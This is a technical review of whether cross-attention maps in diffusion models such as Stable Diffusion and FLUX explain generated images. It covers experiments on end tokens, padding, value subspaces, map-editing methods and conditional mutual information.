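| words only | 0.241 | 0.539 | 0.673 |

Zeroing the end tokens' vectors reduced CLIPScore by 0.070, over six times the 0.011 reduction from zeroing the words' vectors. The end tokens also had the larger effect when the vectors were replaced with random noise instead of zeros.

CLIPScore may favour the end tokens, though, because CLIP represents a text by its end token's vector, which is similar to the one used to make the picture. BLIP-VQA doesn't have this problem, and removing the words lowers its score by 0.153 out of 0.900, a much larger drop than on CLIPScore. That is still less than half the drop from removing the end tokens. The words seem to help with details that the end tokens convey poorly.

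The end tokens also affect the picture mainly early in the run. When Yi and colleagues used the other prompt's end tokens only at the start and then switched back, the picture still matched that other prompt almost as well as if they had never switched back, unless they did so within the first few steps.

### Swapping keys and values separately

An end token's key helps set the attention weights, and its value is what it adds to the image. Yi and colleagues separated the two by computing keys and values from separate sets of text vectors. They took the end tokens' keys, values, or both from a second prompt.

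| Taken from the second prompt | CLIPScore, first prompt | CLIPScore, second prompt | BLIP-VQA, first prompt | BLIP-VQA, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end tokens' keys | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.713 | 0.238 |
| end tokens' values | 0.254 | 0.263 | 0.372 | 0.398 |
| both | 0.236 | 0.276 | 0.333 | 0.444 |

The images still matched the first prompt when only the keys were swapped. Swapping only the values produced most of the effect of the full swap, with the images matching the second prompt slightly better than the first.

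The first row also gives a baseline for the zeroing experiment, since a picture has a CLIPScore of about 0.19 for a prompt that had almost no influence on it. The full prompt's score is 0.311. The end tokens alone cover over 90% of the gap between these scores, and the words alone cover about 40%. These percentages are rough because the two experiments used different sets of prompts.

Yi and colleagues also measured how much the attention weights changed when they swapped the keys. They used the KL divergence, which is Σ p log(p/q) for weights p before the swap and q after it, and is zero if nothing changes. The change was small compared with the difference between the original weights and equal weights. They suspect this is because the start token has most of the weight, so changing the other keys can't move much of it.

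That comparison can make a change look small. In the bicycle example, a new key might halve the end token's weight, from 0.05 to 0.025, and shift the difference to the start token. The end token would then add half as much, but the KL divergence would be only 0.01, compared with 0.77 for even weights over the three tokens. The pictures are better evidence than the divergence that the keys matter less here.

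These results make it hard to treat maps as explanations, because maps are computed from queries and keys alone. Swapping only the values leaves the maps in the first cross-attention layer of the first step unchanged, and later maps change only because the picture has started to change. An end token affects the picture mainly through its values, which its map leaves out.

### A map for "chair" without a chair

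A word's map can even take the shape of the wrong object. Yi and colleagues plotted the maps for some of their prompts with exchanged end tokens. In one case, the map for "chair" had the shape of an object from the other prompt, which the caption calls "paint". The word "chair" received attention, but no chair appeared in the picture, although the word "leather" did affect it.

They attribute the difference to the order in which the picture forms. The end tokens settle the overall shape in the first steps. Positions inside that shape then match "chair" better than the background does, so the map for "chair" takes on the outline of an object that isn't a chair. The layer still adds the value of "chair" at those positions, but to produce a chair it would have to change a shape that is already settled. "Leather" can still take effect because it names a material, which can be applied to any shape.

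This also fits the first bird example, where the shape came from the end tokens. But Yi and colleagues support the explanation with pictures and don't count how often nouns and adjectives affect the image, so it's hard to tell how general the pattern is.

Tang and colleagues' outline test would leave this case out, because there is no chair to outline.

### How much is due to numbers

End tokens far outnumber the words in a short prompt. "A blue bird" has three words, leaving room for 73 end tokens in Stable Diffusion 1. If each end token gets a weight of 0.001 at some position, their total is 0.073, more than three times the weight of a word with 0.02. Yet a map for any single end token would look faint next to the map for that word. Comparing the end tokens' total weight with a word's requires adding up the columns for all the end tokens.

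Yi and colleagues tested whether the number of end tokens matters by repeating the words of a prompt several times, which left less room for end tokens. The more they repeated the words, the more the pictures followed the prompt the words came from. Part of the end tokens' influence in the swaps therefore comes from how many of them there are. The test can't show how large that part is, because repetition adds words as well as removing end tokens.

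The copies aren't equally useful either. Yi and colleagues found that earlier end tokens had more influence than later ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the copies' vectors became less similar to the first end token's vector along the sequence, and that this similarity fell much more sharply for complex prompts than for simple ones. Later copies may lose some of the detail in a long prompt.

Kim and No think that duplication also makes Stable Diffusion 1 reproduce training images. They note that all previously reported prompts that trigger this have fewer than 40 tokens, which leaves more than 30 near-copies of the end token. When they padded with exclamation marks instead and masked the one remaining end token, the model mostly stopped reproducing training images, but its pictures still matched their prompts. The exclamation marks come after the prompt, so their vectors can carry its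 content too, and a "!" might help draw a bird even though the symbol has no connection to birds.

The problem also largely disappeared in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which doesn't pad with end tokens. This fits Kim and No's account, but version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, which could explain the change.

Unlike the other results, *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (2024) finds that zeroing all the end tokens can leave a picture with similar content. It also finds that the end tokens' vectors are highly redundant, so a few directions capture most of what is in them. The CLIPScore of 0.241 for words alone is an average, so some prompts could still work well without the end tokens, perhaps those with a single familiar object. The end tokens dominate on average, but they may not in a particular picture.

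### Padding in other models

*Padding Tone* compares six models. It replaces the unwanted vectors with "clean" padding, taken from a prompt that contains only padding. This avoids using zero vectors, which the UNet may never have received as input. It used 500 prompts with ten seeds each.

Stable Diffusion 2 barely uses its padding, but a single end token can carry most of a prompt even without dozens of copies. When *Padding Tone* replaced everything except the end token, the CLIPScore was 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt. In Stable Diffusion XL, the scores were 0.30 and 0.34. *Padding Tone* didn't test whether the end token would outweigh words from another prompt.

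Padding matters much more when the text encoder has been trained for image generation. One of the six models pairs a UNet with LLaMA, a language model that was trained this way. Images made from its padding alone were closer to the originals than images made from the words alone. Most of the content was near the front of the padding. The first fifth gave a CLIPScore of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17. Word maps for this model would therefore leave out the tokens that matter most.

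In FLUX, the padding contains almost nothing about the prompt when it leaves the text encoder, but it gains content as FLUX updates the text vectors during image generation. When *Padding Tone* kept only the padding during denoising, the CLIPScore was 0.22, compared with 0.10 for clean padding and 0.33 for the full prompt. The pictures often kept the look of the original, such as a cosy style, without matching everything in the prompt. In FLUX's attention maps, padding tokens also get a lot of attention on the main objects.

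### What is left in a word's vector

Even if the words had more influence than the end tokens, a map for "skateboard" would be informative only if the vector at that position represented a skateboard. To test this, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, encoded the whole prompt, kept the vector for one token, replaced all the others with vectors from a prompt of padding, and generated a picture from the result. A vision-language model then checked whether the picture showed what the word or phrase names. The test covered 1,053 prompts with almost 3,900 different words and phrases, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the model.

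In FLUX, 11% of the items had no token that could produce the right picture. In SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, 55% had none, including "skateboard". When an item did have such a token, it was usually the item's last, like "square" in "times square". This is expected, because each token in the encoder can draw only on earlier ones. In SDXL-Turbo, 62% of the pictures made from the end token alone matched the whole prompt, compared with 73% of those made from the full set of vectors.

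The 55% may overstate the share of words with empty vectors. Kaplan and colleagues point out that their method also replaces the end token with one from an empty prompt. This may make the picture less specific, so a vector that works well with its own end token could fail the test. FLUX also differs from SDXL-Turbo in more than its text encoder, since it has no UNet. The figures are good evidence that word vectors from CLIP are weak on their own, but they don't measure how much a word adds in a normal run.

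For words with several tokens, the results suggest looking at the last token's map before averaging. But in FLUX, the useful token can be anywhere in the word, because the main text encoder processes text in both directions. For example, "pelican" splits into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican. In either case, averaging gives equal weight to tokens that represent the word and tokens that don't.

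A vector can also represent the wrong thing because of other words in the prompt. In FLUX, the vector for "pool" in "a pool by a table" produces a pool table, while in "a pool by a chair" it produces a swimming pool. Given the prompt "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", FLUX draws a zebra crossing. Kaplan and colleagues checked almost 16,000 pairs of items and found that one affected the other's vector in about 11% of them.

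To find out whether such mistakes begin in the text encoder, they collected 110 prompts in which a word's meaning was clear to people but the model drew the wrong one. In 93% of cases, the word's vector on its own produced the wrong meaning. Replacing it with a vector from a shorter phrase, such as "standing zebra", reduced the share of wrong pictures from 94% to 14% in the faster of two versions of FLUX. Because the rest of the prompt stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the word's vector caused the mistakes.

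In CLIP, "table" could take in information from "pool", but not the reverse, because "table" comes later in the prompt. The end token could take in information from both. If a UNet model mistakenly drew a pool table, the map for "table" might fit it perfectly without showing where the mistake came from.

### What the values write into the image

The experiments so far swap or remove whole vectors. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looked instead at the matrices that turn text vectors into image features. In each head, multiplying the value matrix by the output matrix gives a single matrix W, which doesn't depend on the attention weights and stays fixed throughout the run. A singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts:

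W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢwᵢᵀ

Each part measures how far a text vector points in the direction uᵢ, multiplies the result by the strength σᵢ, and adds it to the image features in the direction wᵢ.

To find the parts that matter for a concept such as Van Gogh's style, Bae and colleagues compared pairs of prompts like "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They averaged the text vectors of each prompt into one vector c and gave every part the score

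σᵢ(c_style · uᵢ − c_plain · uᵢ)

A part gets a large positive or negative score if the style changes that part's output. They ranked the parts from all heads together by absolute score, then weakened or strengthened the top few percent while the model generated a picture.

Removing the top 15 to 20% usually removed the concept and left the rest of the picture recognizable, while removing more than 30% could damage the whole picture. Keeping only the selected parts left patterns of brushwork without a scene for Van Gogh and glowing outlines for neon light. For nudity it left whole figures, so not every concept is as easy to isolate as a style.

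On one set of prompts designed to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nudity, removing 20% of the parts reduced the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity from 25.0% to 4.2%. On the hardest set, the share fell from 97.9% to 41.1%. RECE, a method that edits the model's weights, did equally well on the first set but reduced the share to 10.5% on the hardest.

A fifth of all the parts is a lot to remove, and the tests don't compare this with removing a random fifth. The images that contain only the selected parts partly make up for the missing comparison, because a random selection would be unlikely to produce neon outlines. Averaging the text vectors also hides which token was responsible. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, most of the vectors in the average come from end tokens, so the scores may largely reflect what those tokens contribute.

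The edits change W but not the query and key matrices, which produce the attention maps. A concept can therefore disappear from the picture even though those matrices stay the same.

### The same argument about language models

Language model researchers had much of this argument before Stable Diffusion existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that assign attention weights to the words of a text and then make a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

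"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether very different weights would change a model's prediction. Neither expectation held up well. The first test used film reviews and compared the ranking of words by attention with their ranking by gradients, which measure how much a small change in each word would alter the prediction. The rank correlation was about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The second test searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave the same prediction. In one negative review, most of the attention was on "waste", but the model was just as sure that the review was negative when the attention was on "was" instead.

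Replacing the network that reads the words in context with one that processes each word separately raised the correlation to about 0.65. Attention seems to be a better guide to a word's importance when the vector at its position contains information about only that word. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, which mixes information between words, so it is closer to the original setup, where the correlation was lower.

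Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all the others, so it wouldn't produce weights that someone picked by hand for one text. They also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

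"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed checking first whether a task needs attention at all. On one news task, giving every word the same weight reduced the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights there can't prove much about whether attention explains the predictions. The paper then used the learned weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions with different attention. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter.

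Both sides have a point that applies to images. Word maps locate objects far better than chance, so they contain information, as Wiegreffe and Pinter would expect. But the "chair" map supports Jain and Wallace's warning against treating the words with the most attention as responsible for the result. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to find out which input words mattered when other methods exist for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judged the debate unlikely to end soon.

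*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) keeps attention weights but corrects them by multiplying each one by the length of the token's projected value vector, as in the bicycle example. In BERT, a language model, the token that separates two passages had very high weights but short value vectors, so the products were small. Higher weights on this token tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69).

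They then tested the idea on a task with known answers. In a network that translates German into English, cross-attention can show which German word each English word comes from. In the best layer for each method, the matching error rate was 29.8% for plain weights and 25.0% for weights multiplied by length.

The same correction would take little computation in Stable Diffusion, since each token needs only one length per head. To combine heads, Kobayashi and colleagues add the weighted vectors and then measure the length of the sum, so that contributions in opposite directions cancel as they do in the layer. Doing this for word maps would require keeping whole vectors at each position instead of single weights, at least within a layer.

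Measuring the length of each token's contribution instead of its attention weight would reduce the start token's share to match what it adds, and would give less weight to heads that add almost nothing. It wouldn't fix the map for "chair", because the length of a contribution doesn't show whether it changed the picture. It also can't separate "pool" from "table" once the text encoder has mixed them.

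## Changing the maps during generation

The most direct way to test whether the attention weights affect the picture is to change them during generation, keep the seed fixed, and see whether the picture changes.

### Copying maps from one run to another

Hertz and colleagues built their editing method, Prompt-to-Prompt, on this kind of intervention. It generates two pictures from the same starting noise, one from the original prompt and one from an edited prompt. Each denoising step has four parts:

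1. The UNet processes the first latent with the original prompt, and the program records the attention weights M.
2. The UNet processes the second latent with the edited prompt, which gives the weights M*.
3. An edit rule combines M and M* into new weights.
4. The UNet processes the second latent again with the new weights in place of M*. The values still come from the edited prompt.

How the program edits the maps depends on how the prompt changes. To replace a word, as in changing "a big red bicycle" to "a big red car", it uses M in the early steps and M* in the rest. To add a phrase, as in changing "a castle next to a river" to "children drawing of a castle next to a river", it copies the columns of the words that both prompts share and keeps the new words' own weights.

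To make a word stronger or weaker, the program multiplies the word's column by a factor c between −2 and 2, so the weights at an image position no longer sum to 1. With c = 2, the word adds twice as much to the image features. With c = 0 it adds nothing, and with a negative c the layer subtracts its contribution. Hertz and colleagues used this method to control the amount of snow on a "snowy mountain". This is good evidence that the vector at the word's position in the prompt affects the picture, but it doesn't test whether the map's spatial pattern matters, because the factor is the same at every image position.

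Copying attention weights can preserve an image's composition. When Hertz and colleagues changed "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" and kept only the seed, the new picture had a completely different structure. When they also copied the weights, the layout and background stayed the same, and the lemons in one corner turned into pumpkins.

They then varied the share of denoising steps in which they copied the weights. With no copying, the new picture lost the original layout. Copying in more steps brought it closer to the original, and copying in every step could prevent the edit. In one example, the edited prompt asked for a car, but the picture still showed a bicycle.

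This is surprising because all the values in that run came from the car prompt, and Yi and colleagues had found that swapping the end tokens' values mattered much more than swapping their keys. But attention weights also depend on the queries, so the copied weights contain information about where the bicycle was in the first picture. Copying them applies the same attention pattern to the second picture at every step.

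### What the copied maps carry

These edits are strong evidence that the maps jointly carry information about layout and that the UNet uses it. They don't show that the map for "bicycle" reveals how that word affected the image. A word swap copies every token's column in every head, and any of these columns could have kept the bicycle in place. The first run's weights may also have reflected a layout that was already forming for other reasons, such as the starting noise.

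Hertz and colleagues came closer to testing a single word when they copied only the column for "butterfly" and changed the rest of the prompt. The butterfly kept its structure and appearance in the new scenes, so one word's map can be enough to preserve an object. It would be useful to copy another word's column instead and check that the butterfly changes. The example comes from Imagen, which doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so it may not apply to a model in which the end tokens carry much of the prompt's information.

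Some edits preserve the background by copying it from the first picture. The 2023 version of the paper by Hertz and colleagues adds a local editing option, which makes masks by applying a threshold of 0.3 to the maps of the old and new words. The program then copies the first picture's latent into the second everywhere outside the combined mask. A background preserved this way is not evidence that the attention weights kept it in place.

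### Less layout in Stable Diffusion

Copying cross-attention weights seems to preserve less of the original image in Stable Diffusion. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, copied only these weights in version 1.5. When they changed a dog in a park into a leopard, the leopard resembled the dog, but the grass changed noticeably. When they changed a blue car into a brown one, the car turned brown but lost its original structure.

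The difference may come from the models. Imagen has extra layers in which each image position divides its attention among the text tokens and the other image positions in a single softmax. In those layers, the attention weights for the text tokens therefore also depend on how the image positions relate to each other.

Self-attention weights preserved the layout much better. When Liu and colleagues copied them in all 16 layers for 90% of the steps, the result closely matched the original picture, so the edit failed. Copying them only in layers 4 to 14, for 40 to 80% of the steps, kept much of the structure and let the object change. *MasaCtrl* (2023) also edits pictures through self-attention and uses cross-attention maps to make a mask.

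Liu and colleagues' editing method leaves cross-attention unchanged and copies only self-attention weights. On four sets of edits, its CLIPScore was 0.06 to 0.38 points higher than Prompt-to-Prompt's on a 100-point scale. On a measure of whether the picture changed in the same direction as the prompt, Prompt-to-Prompt scored about 0.24, and Liu and colleagues' method scored 0.004 to 0.032 higher. Neither score measures whether the edits preserved the layout, so the evidence for that comes mainly from example pictures.

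### What a classifier can learn from a map

Liu and colleagues suspected that copying cross-attention maps also carries over features of the old word. To test this, they trained small neural networks to identify a word from attention maps alone. They used ten animals in prompts like "a dog standing in the park" and ten colours in prompts like "a red car", with 200 seeds for each. They averaged each layer's maps over the denoising steps and tested the layers separately.

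The table shows their results averaged over layers and classes. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Map given to the classifier | What it had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| cross-attention, animal word | animal | 94% |
| cross-attention, colour word | colour | 86% |
| cross-attention, "car" | colour | 32% |
| cross-attention, "a" | colour | 12% |
| self-attention | animal | 40% |
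| self-attention | colour | 13% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a cross-attention map is a set of weights that also contains features of its word. They think this explains why copying the maps for a black car stopped it from turning coral, and why copying the maps of unchanged words could also spoil an edit.

The result for "a" suggests a simpler explanation for the high accuracy, which is that the classifier may have learned to recognize the effects of different keys, for example if "orange" usually gets a little more weight than "green". CLIP's text encoder is causal, so "a" has the same key whatever colour follows it, and the classifier could learn almost nothing about the colour from its map. The colour words have different keys, and the key for "car" can also vary because "car" comes after the colour. When Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on cars and tested it on other objects,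 its accuracy fell to about 50%, which means that much of what it had learned applied only to cars.

High accuracy also doesn't show that the UNet uses the information. The layer uses a copied map only to weight the new prompt's values, so the map can't pass on the old colour directly. The old weights might give "coral" too little attention on the car. One could test this by scaling the copied map to the average weight that "coral" normally gets. If the car then turned coral, the problem would be the amount of attention rather than features of "black" in the map.

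### Making a neglected word's map stronger

Some methods change the maps indirectly, by adjusting the latent until the UNet produces the maps they want. *Attend-and-Excite* does this to restore missing objects. It averages the 16 × 16 maps over layers and heads, removes the start token and applies another softmax to the remaining tokens. It then smooths each object's map and finds the object whose highest value is lowest. With Aₛ for the smoothed map of object s, the quantity to reduce is

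L = maxₛ (1 − max Aₛ)

The program calculates how small changes to the latent z would affect L, and moves the latent in the direction that reduces it:

z′ = z − α∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of L and α sets the size of the update. The UNet then denoises z′ instead of z. The program makes this update during the first 25 of 50 steps. At three of those steps, it repeats the update up to 20 times if an object's highest value is still below a set minimum, which rises from 0.05 to 0.8 over the three steps.

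In one study, 65 people chose among sets of pictures from four methods. For prompts with two animals, 90.7% of the choices went to *Attend-and-Excite* and 2.3% to ordinary Stable Diffusion. For prompts with coloured objects, *Attend-and-Excite* got about 77%.

Multiplying the weights directly worked much less well than changing the latent. *Attend-and-Excite* tested Prompt-to-Prompt's re-weighting on 20 prompts of each type and found that re-weighting often failed to restore missing objects. It also captioned the pictures with a model and measured how similar the captions were to the prompts. For prompts with two animals, re-weighting scored 0.771 and *Attend-and-Excite* scored 0.803. Ordinary Stable Diffusion had scored 0.767 on the full set of prompts. If there is no clock in the picture, multiplying the map for "clock" only strengthens the word where it already had some weight. Changing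 the latent can also create a new place for the clock.

### Aligning the maps of adjectives and nouns

*Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar update to put colours and other attributes on the right objects. Given "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo", Stable Diffusion may draw a yellow sunflower and a pink flamingo. The paper's method, SynGen, uses a grammar parser to find which noun each adjective describes. It then adjusts the latent so that the maps for "pink" and "sunflower" become more like each other and less like the maps for other words.

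To compare two maps, SynGen scales each one to sum to 1 and calculates

dist(A, B) = ½ KL(A‖B) + ½ KL(B‖A)

where KL is the KL divergence. The quantity to reduce is the total distance between matching words minus the average distance to unrelated words. Like *Attend-and-Excite*, SynGen changes the latent in the first 25 of 50 steps. Rassin and colleagues found that fewer steps often left the attributes wrong, while intervening in all 50 produced more blurred pictures.

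People then checked the pictures for correct attributes, incorrect attributes and missing objects. An attribute counted as both correct and incorrect if it appeared on its own object and also on another. The short prompts came from *Attend-and-Excite*, and the longer ones were COCO captions with at least two colours, some with the colours swapped.

| Prompts | Method | Correct attributes | Incorrect attributes | Missing objects |
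|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | Stable Diffusion | 59.1% | 68.6% | 20.6% |
| short | Attend-and-Excite | 81.9% | 63.8% | 1.4% |
| short | SynGen | 94.8% | 23.8% | 2.8% |
| captions | Stable Diffusion | 52.7% | 27.2% | 36.6% |
| captions | Attend-and-Excite | 56.3% | 26.4% | 33.2% |
| captions | SynGen | 63.7% | 14.4% | 34.4% |

SynGen greatly reduced the number of misplaced attributes on both sets. It also restored most of the missing objects for short prompts, but made little difference to missing objects for captions.

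Rassin and colleagues' method pulls the maps of an adjective and its noun together and pushes unrelated maps apart. They compared the full method, each part alone and ordinary Stable Diffusion on 100 difficult prompts, asking raters to choose the best picture for each. The full method won for 27 prompts, ordinary Stable Diffusion for 4, pushing alone for 3 and pulling alone for none. Pulling alone often left out objects, so the test doesn't isolate its effect on colour. But the results suggest that moving the map for "red" onto a crown isn't a reliable way to get a red crown.

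### Do these gains show that the original maps were faithful?

*Attend-and-Excite* argues that when an image leaves out a frog named in the prompt, the original map for "frog" is misleading, and that the maps become a faithful explanation once the method has restored the frog. The method's success therefore can't show that the original map was faithful. The improved map highlights the frog, but this shows only that the map locates it in the image.

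A strong map can also appear without a complete object. When *Attend-and-Excite* skipped the smoothing step, its update made the map for "crown" very strong in a small area on a rabbit's head, but the picture had no full crown. In another picture, the update strengthened the map for "dog" on a silhouette that had a dog-like head but was not a complete dog.

To raise the attention on "frog", the update has to change the image features so that their queries better match the word's key. If features that match "frog" usually occur where there is a frog, this change makes one more likely to appear in the picture. A separate image classifier can steer a diffusion model in much the same way, even though it has no role in ordinary generation. The gains therefore show that the match between queries and keys is a useful guide to what is in the picture, but not that the original attention weights on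 "frog" caused what the model drew.

### Removing the prompt in the late steps

The maps are sharpest late in the run, when the prompt has little influence. To measure that influence, Yi and colleagues generated 30,000 pictures from COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50 denoising steps. They repeated the runs using only the prediction for the empty prompt in the last steps, and compared the new pictures with the originals. The table shows the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two pictures in each pair and the average absolute difference between the pictures themselves.

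| Last steps without the prompt | CLIP similarity | Average difference | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.011 | 7.8% |
| 20 | 0.996 | 0.022 | 18.1% |
| 30 | 0.971 | 0.043 | 27.2% |
| 40 | 0.838 | 0.087 | 35.2% |
| 50 | 0.539 | 0.195 | 48.5% |

Removing the prompt for the last 20 steps left the pictures almost unchanged, while removing it for the last 40 changed them considerably. (Yi and colleagues write that removing it for 20 steps saves over 27% of the computation, but their measurements give that saving for 30 steps.)

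Pictures made without the prompt at any step still had a similarity of 0.539. The 0.838 reached by using the prompt for only the first ten steps therefore covers about 65% of the gap between 0.539 and 1, and using it for the first 30 covers 99%. However, CLIP similarity may not reflect small changes. Measured by the average difference, removing the prompt for the last 20 steps changed the pictures about 11% as much as removing it altogether, so the prompt may still affect some details in those steps.

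The result was similar in Stable Diffusion 2.1, with CLIP similarities of 0.998 after 20 steps without the prompt and 0.902 after 40. The timing may differ in other models. In PixArt-α, which doesn't use a UNet, the similarity had already fallen to 0.935 after 20 steps.

Late maps can therefore be sharp even when the prompt has very little influence on the image. In a 50-step run, 40% of the token maps that DAAM adds up come from the last 20 steps. Those maps may improve the outline of a zebra, but by then the model could have finished almost the same zebra without the prompt.

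### Changing one head at a time

*Patch Explorer* (Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for changing the output of individual cross-attention heads while a model generates a picture. The user chooses a head, a range of steps and some of the image positions. The tool can then multiply the head's output there by a number, or replace it with the output the head would give for a different text.

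With this tool, Grabe and colleagues found two heads in the same layer that affect a unicorn's horn. Setting their output to zero removed the horn, and increasing it made the horn more prominent. The same heads also affected other animals' horns. For the prompt "Pegasus", using the text "unicorn" in the relevant heads and positions gave the winged horse a horn. Weakening a head in another layer removed its wings and left an ordinary horse.

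These edits show that single heads can have a specific effect on a picture. They are stronger evidence of this than a map that highlights a horn, because they change what the head adds to the image features. But Grabe and colleagues give only examples, and don't report how often the edits work over many prompts and seeds, or how often changing other heads has the same effect.

Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, instead remove a word from the prompt and measure how much each head's token contributions change. Their score can show which heads respond to the word, but a head that responds strongly might still have little effect on the picture.

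Multiplying a head's output also changes every token's contribution. The horn may depend on the vector for "unicorn", on the end tokens or on both. To find out, one could set the contribution of "unicorn" to zero in those two heads and leave the other tokens' contributions unchanged.

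## Removing a word and comparing the change with its map

You can test a word's causal influence by leaving it out of the prompt, which requires no change to the attention layers. For "red", you generate one picture from "a man riding a red bicycle" and another from "a man riding a bicycle" with the same seed, then subtract one from the other. If the map for "red" shows where the word affected the picture, the two pictures should differ most where the map is bright. Removing a word that gets a lot of attention should also change the picture more than removing one that gets little.

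### Small edits and large changes

Tang and colleagues considered a test like this before choosing attention. Perturbation methods change the input slightly and record how the output changes, but in pilot experiments even minor perturbations produced significantly different images. Gradient methods would have needed a backward pass through all the denoising steps for every pixel.

These reasons are practical and don't settle the causal question. If leaving out one word changes the whole picture, a map that is bright on a single object misses most of that word's influence.

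Classifier-free guidance probably accounts for some of the large changes. At the first step, both runs start from the same latent and make the same prediction for the empty prompt, so that prediction cancels when you subtract one run from the other:

ε₁ − ε₂ = w · (ε(full prompt) − ε(shortened prompt))

A guidance scale of 7.5 therefore makes the word's immediate effect 7.5 times as large. From the second step on, the two runs also have different latents, and the difference can keep growing.

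### Starting from a photograph

Kong and colleagues ran the test on COCO photographs with Stable Diffusion 2.1. This requires inversion, which means running the model backwards to find noise that leads to a given photograph:

1. The autoencoder turns the photograph into a latent.
2. A deterministic solver runs the denoising process in reverse for 100 steps, with the photograph's caption as the prompt, until the latent is noise.
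3. As a check, the model denoises this noise with the same caption. Kong and colleagues almost always got the original photograph back with high fidelity.
4. The model denoises the same noise again with one word left out or swapped for another.

The swaps used pairs of similar things, including dog and cat, zebra and horse, bed and table, bear and elephant, and airplane and kite. Typically, much of the photograph's detail survived and only the parts related to the changed word differed. In some cases, changing the prompt had almost no effect.

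Unlike ordinary random noise, the noise that inversion produces lets the model rebuild a particular photograph. This is a drawback here, because the starting noise may make an object reappear even when the prompt no longer mentions it.

### What a word adds to the rest of the caption

Kong and colleagues compared DAAM's attention maps with conditional mutual information (CMI) to find out whether anything predicts the effect of changing a word. CMI measures how much knowing a word reduces uncertainty about the picture when you already know the rest of the caption.

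A diffusion model can estimate CMI because it predicts noise, and it should predict noise better when it has a better description of the picture. The estimate adds random noise to the picture's latent and has the UNet predict that noise twice, once with the full caption and once without the word. With y for the word and c for the rest of the caption, the information at position j is

iⱼ = ½ ∫ E[ (εⱼ(c) − εⱼ(c, y))² ] dα

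Here εⱼ is the predicted noise at that position, E is the average over random draws of noise, and α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. The integral adds up the results across noise levels, from nearly pure noise to an almost clean picture.

Suppose the UNet predicts 0.50 at one position and noise level with the full caption. If it predicts 0.49 without the word "bed", the squared difference is 0.0001. If it predicts 0.20 without the word "zebra", the squared difference is 0.09, which is 900 times as large. The squared differences at all positions form a map for the word, and their sum is the word's total for the picture. Since the positions are cells of the latent, this map is no finer than the 64 × 64 attention maps.

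It may seem odd that the formula doesn't check whether the word made the prediction more accurate. The more obvious measure would be the reduction in squared error. If d is the change in the prediction when the word is added, and b is the error that remains with the full caption, then the reduction is

(b + d)² − b² = d² + 2bd

For a perfect denoiser, the term 2bd averages to zero, because if the remaining error were related to d, the denoiser could still be improved. That leaves d², the quantity in the formula. Kong and colleagues prefer this version because it varies less between random draws and is never negative. A real UNet is not a perfect denoiser, so the result is an estimate that could be too high or too low.

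CMI has a built-in advantage over attention in predicting what happens when a word is removed, because it is computed by running the UNet with and without that word. It also includes any effect the word has through the vectors of later words and the end tokens, while an attention map shows only the weight on the word's own vector.

### How well the two measures predicted the change

Kong and colleagues measured the change in a picture as the L2 distance between the old and new versions, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. For each measure, they computed an image-level correlation across many pictures, between the word's total in a picture and the total change in that picture. They also computed a pixel-level correlation within each picture, between the map and the change at each position, and averaged it over pictures.

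An invented example with four positions shows why both are necessary.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Correlation with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| map for the word | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| change in one place | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| same change, 100 times weaker | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| change everywhere | 5 | 6 | 4 | 9 | −0.32 |

The pixel-level correlation is 0.99 even when the change is far too weak to see, because correlation ignores scale. The image-level comparison would detect the difference in strength, but not whether the change was in the right place.

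These were the results when they left words out:

| Level | CMI | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| image | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| pixel | 0.27 | 0.21 |

CMI did better than attention at both levels, and Kong and colleagues call it a much better predictor at the image level. But neither measure predicts much. Based on the squared correlations, CMI accounts for about 12% of the variation in total change and attention for about 6%.

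The reliability of the gap depends on the number of pictures. The paper describes the image-level test as using COCO100-IT, a sample with ten pictures for each of ten kinds of object. With 100 pictures, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.09, so a gap of 0.10 could easily be chance. However, the paper reports errors of only about 0.01, about what all 6,927 examples in COCO-IT would give. If the test used the full set, the gap is very unlikely to be chance.

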